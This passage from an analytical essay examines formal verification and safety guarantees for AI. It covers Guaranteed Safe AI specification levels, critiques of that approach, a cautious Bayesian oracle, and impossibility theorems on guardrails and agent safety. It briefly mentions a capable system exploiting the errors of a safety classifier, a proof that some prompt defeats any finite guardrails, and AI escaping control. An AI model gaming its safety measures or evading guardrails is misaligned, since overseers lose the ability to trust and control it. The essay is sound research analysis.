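Researchers also responded by moving the assumption about hardware to a lower level. In 1989 a group at the Texas company Computational Logic published machine-checked proofs that linked programs in a small language, through an assembler, to the design of a microprocessor. The remaining assumption was mainly that the physical circuits behave like the logic gates in the design. Such assumptions can fail, as in the Rowhammer attack, where software reads certain memory cells so often that bits change in neighbouring cells. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have compromised some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

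Smith was concerned with what the model omits, and Fetzer with whether the machine works. Labels and classifiers have no special role in either argument. For example, an engineer can test a memory chip without labels or a classifier, by writing bits to it and reading them back.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a world model, which predicts the effects of the AI system's actions, with a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must show that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or give an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. They rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The table below uses their levels, but the right-hand column is not from their paper.

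| Level | Specification | Where its words get their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intuitions of a group of human judges | Human judgement |
| 2 | Ordinary language that an AI system interprets | A model |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Definitions that end in measurements or conventions |
| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks for some concepts | Classifiers |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | Definitions that people have read |
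| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | Definitions that nobody has yet written |
| 7 | Everything that people might want in every context | Unknown |

The rules for safe following distances belong at level 3, and a network used inside a specification to detect stop signs belongs at level 4. Level 4 ranks higher even though the network can be wrong, presumably because level 4 covers concepts that nobody can write down.

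Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Doing so would take a very detailed world model, and some cases of "harm" would still be disputed. They also warn that a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it. This is a particular problem at level 4, where the system might find exactly those inputs on which the network is wrong.

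Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification will produce strong guarantees about physical systems any time soon. Engineers used it on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proof covered only the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

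His main example is a machine that makes DNA. He argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A critical comment on Dickson's post objects that the proposal was much narrower than Dickson described. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires comparing sequences, not simulating bodies. Dickson also criticized earlier work by Omohundro and Max Tegmark. Omohundro describes a machine that makes only sequences carrying a digital signature from an authority. If anyone tampers with the machine, sensors erase its cryptographic keys. He adds that one can prove things about a physical system without simulating it, since one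 can prove that a weight swinging on a spring conserves energy without following its motion.

The signature scheme replaces the hard biological question with one about cryptography, but it still depends on human labels, because each signature records a committee's judgement that a sequence is safe. The proof ensures that an intact machine follows the committee's decisions, but those decisions can be wrong.

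A guarantee also requires knowing that the machine is intact. Dickson asks how a buyer could tell that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden defects. He thinks the user of a chatbot on a distant server has no way to tell. Inspectors and tamper sensors can provide empirical evidence about a machine, but this evidence doesn't consist of labelled examples or a trained classifier's output.

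Dickson attributes to supporters of the approach the hope of failure rates of zero. This fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote in 2023 of AI that provably never lies or escapes. It is less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, who accept a limit on the probability of failure, as does the 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme that David Dalrymple designed. Suppose a world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A system that is provably safe in the model then remains safe in the world for n steps with a probability of at least

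(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million and 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. The proof is the same for both values, so somebody has to establish ε by other means.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof relative to a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to list the specific things that could go wrong and examine those directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reply if the assumptions become easier to check, as they do when they concern stopping distance instead of the recognition of pedestrians. It is weaker for advice, where the new assumptions concern what people will do after reading it.

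They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be dangerous, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because a dangerous system needs to find only one way to cause harm, while a guarantee has to rule out all of them.

Bridges are a more encouraging comparison. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. Omohundro suggests proving that bridges designed by AI follow the rules that human engineers use. Another participant in the discussion answered that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that he could follow modern design principles and still build a bridge that collapses. Both may be right, since the rules have a good record, but that record comes from bridges designed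 by people who weren't looking for loopholes.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a way to act cautiously when it is unclear which world model is right. Suppose three hypotheses are under consideration:

| Hypothesis | Weight, given the evidence | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.9% | 2% |
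| C | 0.1% | 40% |

The weighted average probability of harm is about 0.3 percent. A cautious system instead uses the worst plausible hypothesis. If "plausible" means a weight of at least 1 percent, the worst plausible hypothesis is B, and the system treats 2 percent as the upper limit on the probability of harm. The limit is valid only if the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, so it fails if C is true or if nobody thought of the true hypothesis.

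The hypotheses could also differ about what counts as harm, for example whether distress does. The method would then account for uncertainty about the specification as well as about the world. Instruments can provide evidence about brakes, but evidence about whether distress counts as harm would presumably have to come from people.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Several published theorems seem to show that guarantees of safety are impossible. Some concern undefined properties, and others concern undecidable ones.

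Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can capture harm completely. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let S be the specification. The entropy H(O) measures uncertainty about O in bits, and the mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of it the specification removes. The theorem states that

I(O; S) < H(O)

whenever something outside the specification determines what is harmful.

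The proof sketch assumes its conclusion at the start by stating that O, being external, contains information that the specification lacks. Suppose a government decides which chemicals to ban, half of the shipments through a port contain banned ones, and a customs program has an exact copy of the government's list. The government's decision is external to the program and H(O) is one bit per shipment, but the program removes all of that uncertainty.

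A later summary, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), derives the result partly from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. The theorem allows the two sides to be equal, as in the port, but it does support a narrower claim. If the description of a case leaves open whether it is harmful, neither a formal rule nor a human labeller can settle the matter from that description alone. For example, if 60 percent of judges call a case harmful, about 0.97 bits of uncertainty remain about what a randomly chosen judge will say. The painkiller question is such a case, because it might come from a nurse or a poisoner.

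Young also recommends physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach. The theorem doesn't apply to these limits, because they have exact definitions and engineers can measure them.

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a proof in 2026 that any finite set of guardrails on an AI system can be defeated by some prompt. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that the proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems. The result can't cover every system that accepts prompts. For example, no prompt can defeat a chatbot that gives the same harmless reply to every message, or remove a notice that separate software displays. The result seems to concern systems that respond flexibly to ordinary language, where it may also be unclear whether an answer breaks a rule. The proof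 doesn't show how to find the prompt. Vassilev wants to make finding it take more resources than attackers have, so measured rates of successful attacks would still matter.

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns exactly defined properties of what programs do. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that run programs. It deliberately leaves "dangerous" undefined and assumes only that somebody has supplied a dangerous program. It then considers an agent that runs some other program first and starts the dangerous one if the first stops. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether the first program stops, which Turing showed no general method can do.

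In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program obeys the rule "never open the safe" if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. The rule has an exact definition, so better labels would not help. Watching the program would eventually reveal a violation if there were one, but could never rule one out.

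Neither result prevents engineers from designing systems they can verify. A gatekeeper can refuse every program without a proof of safety. It will then reject some safe programs, perhaps including the one that tests Goldbach's conjecture, but it will never admit an unsafe one if its proof checker is sound. Pérez-Acle similarly argues that a gatekeeper can work from a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

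Franco and Gershenson prove that safety is decidable when an agent's memory and running time have fixed limits, though the general problem is still too hard to solve in practice. That difficulty is also for the worst case over all agents, and a particular agent may be easier to check. For example, an engineer could give an agent ten fixed tools, none of which can run other programs, and examine each one. If none is dangerous, the agent is safe by Franco and Gershenson's definition. They warn that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so the engineer would have to consider the whole group.

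Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a related trade-off. If an AI system never makes a false claim about whether a program stops, and people assume this, then there is a program that those people can easily prove will stop but that the system can never report as stopping. In the simplest version, the program runs the system on the program's own code and runs forever if the system's output is "stops". The system can still give correct answers about many other programs. Panigrahy and Sharan treat the difficulty of formally specifying safety as a separate problem.

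| Claim | Kind of problem | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| No specification captures harm completely | Undefined property | Exact limits on speed, force and reach |
| Some prompt defeats any finite guardrails | Partly an undefined property | Protections that no prompt can change |
| No algorithm predicts the safety of every agent | Undecidable property, with "dangerous" taken as given | Agents with a fixed set of examined tools |
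| No checkable rulebook certifies every safe program | Undecidable property | Gatekeepers that demand a proof |
| An accurate, trusted system can't match people on every program | Undecidable property | Systems that sometimes abstain |

### What a guarantee can end in

If the empirical premise does not have to concern labels or classifiers, it matters what kind of premise a guarantee rests on, because each kind has different checks and weaknesses.

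| End point | Who can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement | Anyone with access and a calibrated instrument | The sensor breaks, somebody blocks it, or it measures the wrong thing |
| Convention | Anyone who can read the rule | People apply different rules, or the rule departs from what they wanted |
| Human judgement | Other people with the same information | People disagree, lack a fact, share a blind spot or get persuaded |
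| Tested classifier | Anyone with the model and a reliable set of correct answers | The input is unfamiliar or manipulated, or the answers used for testing were wrong |

Measurements are the easiest to check independently, because a second laboratory can repeat them with different equipment. But people can still draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate sensor, as operators did from the panel light at Three Mile Island.

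A convention can't be false in the way a measurement can, but it can be a poor choice. If regulators say that cars may assume a maximum braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, that figure is the rule, though another might have saved more lives. Conventions also fail when people don't share them. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program gave the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds and another treated the figures as newton-seconds, a mismatch that could have occurred even if each program met its own specification.

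Human judgement can cover concepts that no instrument measures, and only the person concerned can settle some questions, such as what a user meant by a request. Its worst failures are hard to notice. Disagreement between annotators shows up in the data, but a mistake they all make does not, such as believing that a picture of a diamond is the diamond itself.

A guarantee that relies on a tested classifier ultimately rests on whatever supplied the correct answers used to measure the classifier's error rate. For a classifier of harmful text, that source is usually human judgement, either on each example or in the written rules from which a model generated the examples. For a network that estimates how slippery a road is, the source can be an instrument that measures friction. Two guarantees may therefore use similar networks with the same measured error rate even though only one depends on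 human judgement.
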